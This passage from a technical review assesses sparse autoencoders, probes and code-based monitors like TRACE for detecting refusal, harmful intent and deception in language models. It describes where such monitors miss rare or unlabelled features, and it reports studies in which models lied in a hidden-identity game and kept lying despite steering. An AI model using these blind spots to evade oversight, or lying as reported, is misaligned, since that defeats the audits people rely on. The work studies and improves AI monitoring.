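The SAE's training data mattered more than which model it was trained on. An SAE trained on the base model (the version before chat training) using conversations reproduced the chat model's refusal direction better than an SAE trained on the chat model using web text. The researchers suspect that harmful instructions are too rare in web text for an SAE to learn a unit for them, but didn't measure how rare they are. They tested only one small model and trained one SAE for each combination of model and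 dataset, so some of the difference could be due to chance.

### When old features take on new roles

*Feature Drift* (Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues, 2026) seems at first to contradict this result. The researchers trained SAEs with 65,536 units on six base models, using 2 billion tokens of general text for each, and applied them to the corresponding chat models. Switching from general text to conversations raised the unexplained variance by about 5%, and switching to the chat model added another 2–3%. SAEs trained on the chat models' activations for such conversations did only about 9% better.

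Galichin and colleagues propose that chat training mostly changes when existing features are active and creates few new ones. To test this, they ran identical text through the base and chat versions and kept the roughly 13–17% of tokens on which the two activations pointed in clearly different directions. The SAE's squared error on the chat activation was 0.3 to 0.7 times the squared distance between the two activations, so the SAE captured something specific to the chat model. Of the units active in either version, only 10–50% were active in both.

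They then looked for refusal in Gemma-2-2B. They ranked the SAE's units by how much more active each was on harmful instructions than on harmless ones, then combined the top units' vectors to match the chat model's refusal direction as closely as possible. They did this once with the chat model's activity and once with the base model's.

| Units combined | Cosine with refusal direction, units ranked in chat model | Cosine, units ranked in base model |
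|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 8 | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| 64 | 0.51 | 0.34 |

The two rankings shared only 5 of their top 64 units. Removing the direction built from the chat model's 64 units cut the share of safe responses to harmful requests from 100% to about 10%, as much as removing the refusal direction. Removing the direction built from the base model's units cut it only to about 70%. Adding the chat model's direction to harmless requests made the model refuse about half of them.

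The two results are more compatible than they seem. A cosine of 0.51 means the 64 vectors account for only about 26% of the refusal direction's squared length. The base SAE contains units that influence refusal but no single code for refusal, much as it took dozens of units in the web-text SAE for Qwen to describe what one chat unit could. Galichin and colleagues also found the relevant units by comparing prompts they had already labelled as harmful or harmless. Someone browsing the dictionary without refusal in mind would have had no reason to group those 64 units.

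Auditors could use feature drift by listing the units whose activity changes most between a base model and its trained version. This can reveal a new behaviour even if it has no unit of its own. However, it requires access to both models, and the units' labels are still based on what they did before the training.

Those labels may be less reliable on unfamiliar text. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) derives conditions that the features of an optimal dictionary must meet, for example that no feature is active only when another one is. Real SAEs meet these conditions on their training data but increasingly violate them as the test data become less similar to it. An audit that puts a model in unusual situations could therefore be using its SAE where the codes violate these conditions most.

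### Training an SAE for a rare subject

If general text contains too few examples of a concept, researchers can collect more. To train specialised SAEs, *Decoding Dark Matter* starts with a small sample of relevant text, called the seed, and uses a retrieval program to find similar passages in a much larger corpus. It then fine-tunes an existing SAE on those passages.

One experiment used 9,200 tokens from physics papers as a seed to select 13.9 million tokens of web text. A 16,384-unit SAE fine-tuned on this selection preserved the model's predictions on physics text better than one fine-tuned on the whole corpus, at the same sparsity. Selecting passages by meaning worked better than selecting them by keyword, especially on physics text in a different format from the seed. Also taking into account each passage's estimated influence on the SAE's error on the seed improved results only slightly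 more. Training repeatedly on the seed itself improved results on similar papers but worsened them on text in the other format.

To measure coverage of rare concepts, *Decoding Dark Matter* lists the ten vocabulary tokens that each unit's vector promotes most strongly, then counts how many of the tokens in physics papers appear on at least one list. The specialised SAE covered many more rare tokens, and the tilted objective, which emphasises large errors, shifted coverage further towards them. This measure is indirect because a unit can promote a word without reliably detecting the concept the word refers to.

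In a second experiment, researchers tested whether specialised units are more useful for correcting a biased classifier. They had trained the classifier to tell professors from nurses using biographies in which every professor was a man and every nurse a woman. They used SAE units to find and remove information about gender, then measured accuracy on the group the classifier handled worst. The specialised SAEs used 8 million tokens retrieved with five biographies as the seed.

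| Accuracy on the worst group | General SAEs | Specialised SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Full dictionary | 76.0% | 88.5% |
| Full dictionary, classifier retrained | 89.0% | 89.5% |
| Dictionary cut to one-eighth | 48.6% | 78.8% |
| Dictionary cut to one-eighth, classifier retrained | 57.1% | 88.5% |

The original classifier scored 24.4%, and one trained on balanced data scored 91.9%. Specialisation helped most when the dictionary was too small, and made almost no difference with a full dictionary and a retrained classifier. The experiment is weaker evidence about rare concepts, since gender is evident in most biographies. The researchers also used labelled, balanced data to choose which units to remove, and an auditor looking for an unknown behaviour has no such data.

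In a small test with 64 units, the tilted objective reduced the largest errors and the errors on rare tokens but slightly raised the average error. It can also make training slower and numerically unstable. However, descriptions of the tilted SAE's units predicted those units' activity on new physics text better than descriptions of the ordinary specialised SAE's units predicted theirs.

What the SAE learns depends on the seed examples used to retrieve its training data. Deceptive passages from novels would retrieve more fiction, and the resulting SAE might learn several kinds of fictional liar but nothing about a model that falsifies its test results. Examples of a model's own misbehaviour would make a better seed, but someone would first have to catch the model misbehaving.

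Selecting varied activations needs no seed. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared random samples with samples picked by farthest-first selection, the method that *Vector Quantized Latent Concepts* uses to initialise its codebook. The varied samples produced units that were easier to describe in 79% of comparisons, but random samples gave better reconstruction. They did not test whether varied samples capture a greater number of rare concepts. Farthest-first selection favoured unusually long activations, so it may not help much to capture a concept that makes up a small part of the activation.

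### What the reconstruction error contains

Whatever an SAE leaves out remains in its error, the difference between the activation and its reconstruction. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) found that a linear function of the activation predicts about half of the error vector and more than 90% of the variation in its squared length. The figures vary between SAEs, from 15% to 72% for the vector and from 70% to 95% for the squared length.

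Missing features could produce this pattern. Suppose an SAE ignores a feature with direction $v$, which has length one and is at right angles to every other feature. The error from that feature is

$$v\,(v \cdot h),$$

where $h$ is the activation. This is a linear function of $h$, so a linear map can predict it perfectly. If the SAE ignores many on/off features of this kind, the squared length of the error is just the number of them that are present, and a linear probe can count them.

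Other faults could also produce linear error. For example, if an SAE always made its reconstructions too short, its error would point in the same direction as the activation. Engels and colleagues checked for this and found a cosine of about 0.5 between the predicted error and the activation. Shortening alone would give a value close to 1, so it can explain only part of the result.

In the middle layers of two Gemma models, the part of the error that a linear map can't predict stayed about the same size as dictionaries grew wider at a fixed sparsity, while the linear part shrank. The features that wider SAEs learned must therefore have come mainly from the linear part. Engels and colleagues also trained new SAEs on each part separately. The one trained on the nonlinear part left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the other, and its units were about five percentage points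 less interpretable. The nonlinear part probably contains fewer missing features, but these differences are modest, and it may still contain some. It also affects the model's predictions about as much as its size would suggest.

The linear result provides very little information about any particular rare feature. Predicting the error from the activation doesn't show how many features are missing or what they mean. The percentages are also averages over tokens. Engels and colleagues fitted their linear maps to 150,000 activations, and a sample that size has only a 14% chance of containing a one-in-a-million feature. Their figures would look the same whether or not the SAE had dropped such a feature.

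An auditor could still check the reconstruction error on each token and treat an unusually large one as a sign that the codes there are incomplete. *Decoding Dark Matter* points out that this wouldn't show which rare feature is responsible. Wider SAEs also tend to have their largest errors on the same tokens as narrower ones, so text that is simply hard to reconstruct would cause many of the large errors.

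### Features that depend on the random start

Some concepts are missing from a dictionary only because of the random weights its training started from. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) trained pairs of SAEs on identical data in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. They matched the units of the two SAEs one-to-one by similarity and counted a pair as shared if both the detectors and the dictionary vectors had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. With 131,000 units on Llama 3 8B, the two SAEs shared only about 30% of their features. With 32,768 units on the much smaller Pythia-160M, they shared 42%.

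More training runs helped less than these figures suggest. If every unit in the Pythia SAE had an independent 42% chance of appearing in each other run, only about 1% of units would appear in just one of nine SAEs. The actual share was about 35%, evidently because some units turn up in nearly every run while many others hardly ever recur.

The units that were active least often had no counterpart in any other training run, and neither did some frequently active units. Many unmatched units were hard to interpret, but some had a clear meaning, such as one for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. A single SAE can therefore miss a meaningful concept that another run on the same data would have found. Wider dictionaries and more active units lowered the overlap between runs, while longer training raised it. SAEs with ReLU and an L1 penalty were more consistent across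 runs than TopK SAEs.

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) offers a less worrying explanation for part of the disagreement between runs. Two runs may find the same small group of dimensions but describe it with different vectors. The paper tested this on synthetic data with 100 features, 20 of which lay in a shared two-dimensional plane. The other 80 reappeared in nearly every run, but each feature in the plane had only about a 25% chance of reappearing. Every run still captures the information in these features, but a code that an auditor has labelled in one SAE may have no equivalent in the next.

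Ghosh and colleagues mention evidence that unstable features contribute little to reconstruction or prediction. Rare features also contribute little to either by definition, so a small contribution is not a reason to dismiss unstable features when searching for rare dangers. Their results also show that SAEs with similar reconstruction can have very different features. For one type of SAE on Gemma-2-2B, reconstruction after 5 million tokens of training was close to that of a reference SAE trained on 500 million, but only 2% of the features closely matched the reference, rising to 29% after 50 million tokens. A concept that occurs once per million tokens would have appeared about five times in the smallest training set.

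### Combining several SAEs

If different runs find different features, one remedy is to use several SAEs together. *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (Gadgil, Lin and Lee, 2026) compares two ways of doing this. In naive bagging, SAEs with different starting weights each reconstruct the activation, and the ensemble averages their outputs. In boosting, the first SAE reconstructs the activation and each later one reconstructs the remaining error. In both methods, the combined code consists of all the active units from all the SAEs.

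Ensembles of eight SAEs were compared to a single wide SAE with the same total number of units and similar sparsity. Stability here is the average cosine similarity between a unit's vector and its closest match in another run.

| Gemma 2-2B | Variance explained | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| One wide SAE | 94.8% | 0.27 |
| Naive bagging | 97.4% | 0.63 |
| Boosting | 99.5% | 0.58 |

Boosting also reconstructed best in two smaller models, where naive bagging did worse than the wide SAE. The gains were smaller in practical tests. When Gadgil and colleagues used the single best unit to detect sentiment, topic or language, the methods differed little compared with the margins of error. Boosting was somewhat better at removing gender information from a classifier. Naive bagging was worse than the wide SAE at this, perhaps because it had so many near-copies of each gender unit that removing 20 units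 left others in place.

None of these tests involved a rare concept. Naive bagging can include a concept that only one of eight SAEs has learned, but averaging the reconstructions reduces that concept to an eighth of its strength. Boosting gives omitted features a better chance of being learned. If the first SAE explains 90% of the variance, a feature it missed entirely makes up ten times as large a share of what remains. But the next SAE also minimises average error, so it will tend to learn the most common omitted features first. By the threshold that Templeton and colleagues measured, eight times as many live units would capture concepts about eight times rarer, which would help little with a behaviour a thousand times too rare for one SAE to learn.

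### What a missing code tells an auditor

How much a failed search should reassure an auditor depends on how likely it was to succeed. Suppose the auditor starts with a probability $q$ that the model represents some dangerous concept. Let $c$ be the chance that the SAE would have a recognisable code for the concept if the model does represent it. If the auditor finds no code, and would not have mistaken another code for it, the probability becomes

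$$\frac{q\,(1-c)}{1-qc}.$$

If $q$ is 10%, 95% coverage lowers the probability to about 0.6%. The 60% coverage that Templeton and colleagues found for London boroughs would lower it to 4.3%, and 1% coverage would lower it only to 9.9%.

An auditor can estimate $c$ by searching the SAE for concepts that the model certainly knows and that are about as common in the SAE's training data as the suspected one. This works reasonably well for a named chemical or a place. It is much less reliable for a hidden objective, since nobody knows how often it is active and it may not correspond to a single direction. High average coverage doesn't resolve that uncertainty, because a dictionary may have a unit for every common concept but none for rare ones.

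Training more SAEs raises $c$ only if their failures have different causes. Changing the random seed can recover a concept that one run missed by chance, but every SAE trained on the same web text will be poor at capturing a behaviour that the text doesn't contain. Training one SAE on conversations, another on coding tasks and a third on transcripts of the model acting as an agent would make their failures more independent.

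An auditor who finds no code for a concept also has only weak evidence that the compressed description lacks it, since several units may express the concept together, as they did for refusal. With labelled examples, the auditor can test this by training one probe on the SAE's reconstruction and another on the raw activation. If only the probe on the raw activation detects the concept, the SAE has discarded it or made it harder to read. If both probes detect it, the reconstruction still contains the information and the auditor has been looking for the wrong label.

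## Detecting deception and harmful intent from codes and from raw activations

Researchers with labelled examples of deception can measure how much information about it a compressor keeps by training one probe on the codes and another on the raw activations, then comparing them on new examples. Since 2025, several groups have run versions of this test on harmful requests, lies and harmful replies. Probes on the codes usually did almost as well as probes on the raw activations when the new examples resembled the training data, and the clearest losses appeared when they didn't.

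### What a gap or a tie means

Most of these studies evaluate a probe by its AUROC, the chance that it gives a randomly chosen positive example, such as a lie, a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. A perfect probe has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. A probe that tends to rate honest answers as more deceptive than lies has an AUROC below 0.5.

If the probe on the codes does worse, the compressor may have discarded the feature or scattered it over many codes. Probing an SAE's reconstruction helps to tell these apart, because a linear probe with weights $w$ computes

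$$w \cdot \hat{h} = (W_{\text{dec}}^{\top} w)\cdot z + w \cdot b_{\text{dec}}.$$

Every linear probe on the reconstruction is therefore also a linear probe on the full code $z$. If a probe on the reconstruction succeeds where a probe limited to a few units fails, the feature is present but spread across many units. If both fail, the SAE has probably lost the feature, although a nonlinear classifier might still recover it from the code.

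Equal accuracy from a probe on the codes and a probe on the raw activations can also mislead. Both probes may rely on the same accidental cue, such as punctuation that differs between harmful and harmless prompts. If both perform near chance, the comparison gives no information about what the compressor lost. A probe that uses 100,000 code units can also match the probe on raw activations even if no single unit means anything like "deception".

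Researchers also had reason to hope that codes would do better on unfamiliar data. A probe on raw activations can use any direction that separates its training examples, including directions that do so only by accident. Restricting the probe to a few meaningful units leaves it fewer accidental cues to use.

### Harmful intent behind jailbreaks

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a test of this hope in March 2025. They trained probes on Gemma 2 9B to detect whether a user's prompt had harmful intent, whether or not the model went on to refuse. The harmful training prompts came from HarmBench and the harmless ones from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions. To make the task harder, they added jailbreaks, text designed to get past a model's safety training. They also made some harmful-looking prompts innocuous, for example by asking only how many words a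 dangerous request contained.

The training set had 4,046 examples. Another 3,850 examples came from other datasets and used two jailbreaks and two innocuous disguises that were not in the training set.

| | Training data | New data of the same kind | Shifted data |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC on raw activations | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.999 |
| Loss when probing the SAE's reconstruction | 0.0009 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
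| Loss after fine-tuning the SAE on conversations | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

On familiar data, the reconstruction seemed to have lost almost nothing. On shifted data, the probe on the reconstruction misranked about one in twenty pairs of harmful and harmless prompts, compared with about one in a thousand for the probe on the raw activation.

No probe on a single unit fitted the training data well. A probe on about 20 units did, but it transferred to the shifted data distinctly worse than the probe on raw activations. The researchers had predicted that it would transfer better.

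Fine-tuning the SAE on conversations closed about half of the gap between SAE probes and the raw probe, but it reduced the reconstruction's loss on shifted data by only about a fifth. Fine-tuning may have helped mainly by gathering the concept into fewer units, rather than by recovering missing information. Adding the probes' own training prompts to the fine-tuning data made no clear difference, so lack of exposure to such prompts is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

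Smith and colleagues infer that the SAE discards relevant information. That is plausible, but a probe trained on the reconstructions may instead have learned a direction that transfers badly, since many directions can separate the training prompts perfectly. Training a new probe on reconstructions of the shifted prompts would help distinguish these explanations. If it scored close to 1, the reconstructions would still contain the information.

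The SAE did help check the data. One of the units that best separated the two training sets seemed to respond to question marks, and the researchers realised that only the harmless set contained questions. They removed this and other accidental differences before training the final probes. This also helped the probe trained on raw activations, which might otherwise have learned the same shortcuts.

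### How far the result generalises

Smith and colleagues' team lowered the priority of fundamental SAE research, citing this and several other negative results. They offer four possible explanations for the few-unit probes' poor transfer and suspect that more than one applies. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts. The SAE may have learned the relevant concepts imprecisely, or missed some of them. It may also represent accidental cues as cleanly as real ones, in which case using few units offers no protection against them.

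Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, objected that the experiment was a poor test of SAEs. He argued that even a perfect dictionary might not give few-unit probes an advantage on new data. On this view, the experiment tests a separate claim, that classifiers generalise better when they depend on a few sensible concepts.

This is a good objection to the few-unit results, but it does not apply to the results from the reconstruction. If the dictionary were missing nothing, a probe on the reconstruction would do as well as one on the raw activation, but it did worse on shifted data. One of the DeepMind researchers similarly replied that a score slightly below the raw probe's would have been acceptable, but a clear gap suggests that the SAE failed to find the right concepts.

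Marks considers it fairer to let a person read the units' descriptions and decide which ones a classifier may use. He and his colleagues had done this to remove gender from a classifier of professions without labelled data that isolated gender. He concedes that deleting gendered words also works well on that task, which makes the result less impressive.

Another participant in the discussion suggested using the codes to predict what the model will do, such as whether it will refuse. An SAE might capture the model's own concept of harm and still do badly on a benchmark that uses a slightly different definition. The model's own concept would be more useful for predicting its behaviour.

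### Scarce, unbalanced, noisy and shifted data

Harmful intent is only one concept, so a broader test is valuable. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) uses 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as whether a headline appeared on a front page or whether a place is in Manhattan. The researchers ran their experiments on Gemma 2 9B and repeated the main ones on Llama 3.1 8B. For each task, they chose the 16 or 128 SAE units whose average activity differed most between the two classes and trained a logistic regression on them.

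With 113 tasks and many possible SAEs, some SAE probe will beat the raw probe by luck. To guard against this, Kantamneni and colleagues imitated a practitioner who picks whichever method does best on validation data. They started with five standard classifiers trained on raw activations, then measured how the chosen method scored on separate test data with and without SAE probes among the options.

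| Condition | Range tested | Effect of having SAE probes |
|---|---|---|
| Plenty of balanced data | Up to 1,024 training examples | Chosen for 14 of 113 tasks; slightly lower average score |
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | No average improvement |
| Unbalanced classes | 5% to 95% positive examples | No average improvement |
| Wrong labels | 0% to 50% of labels flipped | No average improvement in a direct comparison |
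| Shifted data | 8 tasks, 300 test examples each | Often worse than logistic regression on raw activations |

The validation data are misleading in the last two conditions, so the researchers compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression. In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, a post about the paper, Kantamneni and Engels call these results substantially more negative than those they published a few months earlier.

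To find out why the SAE probes transferred badly, they took three shifted tasks and had a language model rank the probe's eight units by how relevant their descriptions were to each task. On one task, finding the phrase "living room" in text, the top unit's description was about mentions of living rooms and the lowest-ranked unit's was about objects in scientific experiments. Using only the top unit raised the AUROC on shifted data by 0.024 on this task and by 0.052 on a second. On the third, identifying politicians, they conclude that the probe needs all eight units. Accidental cues therefore explain part of the poor transfer, and a person can remove some of these cues by reading the unit descriptions.

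SAEs with more active units gave better probes, while dictionary width mattered little. This fits the evidence that many published SAEs are too sparse.

The tests with scarce and unbalanced data limit the probe's labelled examples, but they don't test concepts that were rare in the SAE's training data. A class that makes up 5% of examples is also far more common than a one-in-a-million feature, and most of the tasks are unrelated to safety. The study is therefore strong evidence that SAEs seldom help someone who already has labels, but much weaker evidence about whether they help detect rare dangers.

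Smith and colleagues cite an experiment on detecting misuse of biology in which SAE probes had a slight advantage because they took each unit's highest activity anywhere in the prompt, which let them use evidence from across the text. They add that Kantamneni and colleagues found SAE probes had no consistent advantage over a raw-activation probe that also reads many tokens.

### Lies of different kinds

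In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) compared how well deception can be detected from the raw activations of Gemma 2 27B and from the codes of an SAE with 131,072 units. They trained seven types of probe, most of them on 1,000 examples of fabrication, omission and exaggeration. They then tested the probes on four kinds of lie from an existing benchmark. In one, the model tries to convince a user of something false about itself, such as that it is human. In another, it denies knowing the user's gender, which it has been trained to keep secret. The other two put the model in a harmful context, where it either picks a wrong answer about a hazardous subject or denies having hazardous knowledge.

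The table gives AUROC for an ordinary linear probe trained on the general examples and for a "ceiling" probe trained on half of each test set and tested on the other half. The ceiling probe uses the model's activation after the model is asked whether its last response was deceptive.

| Kind of lie | General probe, raw | General probe, SAE | Ceiling probe, raw | Ceiling probe, SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
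| False claims about itself | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Secret about the user's gender | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Wrong answer in a harmful context | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Denial of hazardous knowledge | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.79 | 0.76 |

Moustafa and colleagues conclude that SAE codes preserve the deception signal without improving it. The general probes provide little support for this, because most scored near or below chance on both codes and raw activations. The ceiling probes, which had labelled examples of the same kind of lie, are better evidence, because their scores on codes were always within 0.03 of their scores on raw activations.

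They also describe the two harmful contexts as an exception in which the SAE helped some probes, but their AUROC figures barely support this. When the model chose wrong answers, none of the seven probes gained more than 0.01. When it denied hazardous knowledge, all seven did worse on the codes. Some probes did catch a larger share of these lies with the SAE at a fixed alarm threshold, but a probe can do that simply by raising more alarms.

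These results can largely be reconciled with DeepMind's. In both studies, probes on codes did almost as well as probes on raw activations when the test data resembled the training data. DeepMind's raw probe also worked on shifted data, so a probe on SAE codes had room to do worse. Here the raw probes mostly failed on shifted data, so comparing them with probes on codes there could show little about what the codes lose.

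### Codes labelled as deception

An auditor without labelled examples of lies might search an SAE's dictionary for units labelled "deception" and monitor those. DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues tested this in *The Secret Agenda* (2025), using a game of hidden identities. The model receives a transcript in which it secretly leads a minority faction and the other players demand to know its side. The rules forbid lying, but the newly elected president can pardon a liar, and the model wins if it becomes president. All 38 models lied at least once, although some played only a few times.

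In Gemma, most units with labels such as "deception and betrayal" or "deception and manipulation" stayed inactive during the lies. Only a unit for secrecy was reliably active. The researchers tried to stop Llama 3.3 70B from lying by adjusting more than 100 units related to deception, identity and concealment, in some cases to the minimum or maximum setting. The model kept lying, sometimes in a different form. The same method did stop it from mentioning bananas.

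Suppressing three units at once did occasionally prevent the lie, but it badly damaged the model's coherence. Setting one unit to its maximum could also make the model lie in response to prompts it otherwise answered honestly. That unit was labelled as tracking people who fall for trickery, so at least one label pointed to something connected with lying.

Wrong or overly broad labels could explain most of this. Templeton and colleagues warned that representing the concept of lying is different from lying, so a unit that represents betrayal as a topic may not activate when the model itself lies.

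The dictionary may also lack a suitable unit. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* reports that three of four leading SAE designs recovered only 7–9% of the true features in synthetic data while explaining about 71% of the variance. DeLeeuw and colleagues did not compare probes on raw activations with probes on reconstructions during the game, so their results don't show whether a feature was missing or badly labelled.

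The interventions may also have been too weak. Suppressing a unit that is already inactive changes nothing. If several units share a concept, suppressing one may leave the others still representing it. In Gemma-2-2B, for example, dozens of units share the concept of refusal. The banana test shows that the method can suppress a topic, but lying, unlike a topic, isn't tied to a few particular words.

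The model was prompted to play the game "ruthlessly to win", so it may represent its statement as a legitimate bluff, like one in a board game. A unit for deceiving a real user could then stay inactive without being faulty. I think the most likely reason the units in Gemma stayed inactive is that their labels describe a different kind of deception. The failure to steer Llama fits all of these explanations.

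In a separate experiment, DeLeeuw and colleagues ignored labels and compared overall SAE activity when Llama agreed to make an insider trade with activity when it refused. The two groups looked distinct in plots, but the units that differed most were for topics such as financial transactions and securities regulation, and agreeing to an illegal trade is not the same as lying about it. A plot is also weaker evidence than a classifier tested on new prompts.

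### Codes that change with the instruction

Comparing activity under different instructions is another way to find relevant units without trusting their labels. In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, Long, Fu and colleagues (2025) asked models to judge statements as true or false. One prompt told the model to be honest, one was neutral and one told it to be deceptive and answer incorrectly. On simple affirmative statements, Llama 3.1 8B was right 97% of the time under the honest instruction and 10% under the deceptive one.

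The average SAE code hardly differed between the honest and neutral prompts, with a cosine similarity above 0.95. It changed sharply under the deceptive prompt, most of all between layers 10 and 16. In several layers, Long and colleagues examined the two units whose average activity differed most between the honest and deceptive prompts. One unit in layer 16 was active almost only under the honest prompt, and one in layer 32 was active mainly under the deceptive prompt.

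This contradicts the idea that SAE codes contain no trace of deception, and it strengthens the case against relying on labels, since a direct comparison found informative units. But the prompts contain different words, such as "honest" and "dishonest", so a unit could track the instruction instead of the lie. Cases where the model was told to deceive but answered correctly could test this. Llama did so about 30% of the time on a set of less tidy claims. A unit that tracks lying should be off in those cases, while a unit that tracks the instruction should stay on.

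Long and colleagues also present the SAE as revealing structure that principal component analysis, a simpler method, missed on the less tidy claims. But their plots of principal components compare true answers with false ones, while their SAE measurements compare one instruction with another, so the two sets of results aren't directly comparable. They tested no interventions, so it is unknown whether changing these units would make the model honest.

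### TRACE, a detector that uses harm labels

*TRACE* (Garg, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives its codes some of the information that an unsupervised dictionary lacks. It monitors a language model as it writes and estimates the risk that the response will be harmful. TRACE builds on CLVQ-VAE, the codebook method that reconstructs a later layer's activations from an earlier layer's, and assigns each token one of 800 codes. It does not change the language model.

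The codebook is trained with harm labels. Besides the usual reconstruction terms, the training loss includes a "region loss" that penalises harm-associated codes when they appear in safe responses and safety-associated codes when they appear in harmful ones. This makes the label part of the relevance variable.

Each code then gets a harmfulness score. If code $c$ appears in $N_c$ training responses, of which $H_c$ are harmful, and $r$ is the overall share of harmful responses, TRACE computes

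$$p_c = \frac{H_c + 10r}{N_c + 10}$$

and rescales the result so that 0 means the overall rate, 1 means always harmful and −1 means never harmful. The tens pull rarely seen codes towards 0. With a third of responses harmful overall, a code that appears in 400 responses, 300 of them harmful, scores 0.61. A code that appears in four responses, three of them harmful, scores only 0.18. This prevents overreaction to a few examples, but it also gives rare codes the weakest scores.

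The detector is a recurrent network, which reads tokens in order and carries a summary forward. At each token it receives the raw activation, the average activation for the assigned code, the code's harmfulness score and a measure of how common the code is. It outputs a hazard $q_t$ between 0 and 1, and the running risk is

$$R_t = 1 - \prod_{i=1}^{t}(1-q_i).$$

The risk can only rise as a response gets longer. A hazard of 1% at every token would take it past the alarm threshold of 0.5 after 69 tokens, so long safe responses could trigger false alarms. On S-Eval, one of the two test sets, most false alarms came from the longest fifth of safe responses. The same was true of Kelp, an earlier detector that reads activations without codes.

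The next table compares the two detectors by F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, when they monitor a response as it is being written.

| Model | Kelp, WildGuard | TRACE, WildGuard | Kelp, S-Eval | TRACE, S-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.803 | 0.837 | 0.896 | 0.935 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.693 | 0.789 | 0.919 | 0.961 |
| InternLM3-8B | 0.735 | 0.734 | 0.904 | 0.918 |

TRACE did better in five of six comparisons. On completed responses it did better in four. Garg and colleagues used their own implementation of Kelp, and some of its scores differ from those in the original paper.

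The codes don't explain the improvement, as further tests on Qwen show:

| Input to TRACE's detector | F1, WildGuard | F1, S-Eval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw activation only | 0.844 | 0.934 |
| Raw activation and codes | 0.837 | 0.935 |
| Codes only | 0.795 | 0.916 |
| Codes only, codebook trained without the region loss | 0.686 | 0.910 |

Adding codes to the raw activation changed F1 by at most 0.007, about as much as it varied between training runs. Using only the raw activation, the detector beat Kelp. Still, the codes alone did well given that they describe each token in fewer than ten bits, while the raw activation has 4,096 numbers.

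The last two rows isolate the effect of the harm labels on the codebook. The region loss closed about two-thirds of the gap between codes and raw activations on WildGuard but made little difference on S-Eval. An auditor looking for an unknown kind of misbehaviour would have no such labels. Harmful responses are also not rare in either test set, making up 16% of Qwen's WildGuard test set and more than half of its S-Eval test set.

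TRACE also uses the codes to intervene. When a token gets a code with a positive harmfulness score, TRACE rotates the token's activation in the direction from that code's average to the average of the nearest benign code. On WildGuard prompts that had originally led Qwen to give harmful responses, this cut the share of new responses judged harmful from 87% to 31%. Refusals on prompts with safe responses rose only from 24.8% to 25.4%. Codes selected for their measured association with harm can therefore support an effective intervention, unlike the labelled units in the game. However, steering also made responses more repetitive, so some of the effect may come from damaged text.

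The codes mainly add a record that people can inspect. To name them, Garg and colleagues gave a language model three separate samples of 25 excerpts for each code and kept a name only if at least two samples led to the same concept. Of the 800 codes in the codebook for Qwen and WildGuard, 796 appeared in at least 25 of the 9,647 training responses, and 422 of these (53%) received a stable name. The remaining four codes were too rare to test, so at most four could have been reserved for patterns that occur in fewer than 0.26% of responses.

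Codes were least likely to have names where a reviewer would particularly need them. For each response, the researchers listed the codes up to the first alarm, or to the end if there was no alarm, and counted consecutive repeats once. The table shows the average share of each kind of code.

| Outcome | Codes named as harmful | Codes named as benign | Codes without a stable name |
|---|---|---|---|
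| Harmful response, detected | 6.0% | 1.0% | 75.8% |
| Safe response, false alarm | 5.0% | 1.3% | 76.3% |
| Harmful response, missed | 1.7% | 8.3% | 64.9% |
| Safe response, no alarm | 0.2% | 26.6% | 41.7% |

False alarms and correct detections had almost the same mix of codes. Many false alarms involved instructional, educational or fictional writing, which is also common in harmful responses. A reviewer could use the record to see what kind of text set off an alarm, but would usually have to read the response to decide whether the alarm was right.

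## Compressing activations into written text

Nearly half of TRACE's codes had no stable name, so a reviewer could see that a response used one of these codes without knowing what it meant. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) avoids the naming step by using a passage of English as its code. NLA descriptions have revealed suspicions that a model never wrote down, but they also contain many false statements. Training rewards a description for helping to rebuild the activation, and a false description can do that almost as well as a true one.

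### From activation to text and back

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues build an NLA from two modified copies of the model they are studying. Let $h$ be an activation from a middle or late layer $\ell$, scaled to length one. The first copy, the verbaliser, receives a prompt to explain a vector. The prompt contains one special token, and the researchers replace that token's input vector with $h$ multiplied by a constant. The verbaliser then writes a description $z$. The second copy, the reconstructor, has only the first $\ell$ layers. It reads $z$, and a learned linear map turns its activation at the final token into an estimate $\hat{h}(z)$ of $h$.

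Unmodified copies fail at this task because the verbaliser has never received a late-layer activation as input and writes nonsense, so training starts with supervised examples. The researchers cut texts off at random points. For each fragment, Claude Opus 4.5 writes a summary listing the features that a language model would probably use to predict what comes next, ending with the role of the final token. The verbaliser learns to write this summary from the activation at the cut, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the summary. This warm start typically gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4.

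The summaries are guesses by a model that saw the text but not the activation. The next stage, reinforcement learning, uses no summaries. In the version for open models, the verbaliser writes several descriptions of each activation, and each description earns the reward

$$r(h,z) = -\|h - \hat{h}(z)\|^2.$$

Training makes descriptions with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely. The reconstructor learns from the same descriptions by ordinary regression. A penalty discourages the verbaliser from drifting far from its starting style, which helps keep the text readable. FVE rises roughly in line with the logarithm of the number of training steps, and the NLAs that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested reached 0.6 to 0.8. For Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, raising FVE from 0.38 to 0.71 took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors.

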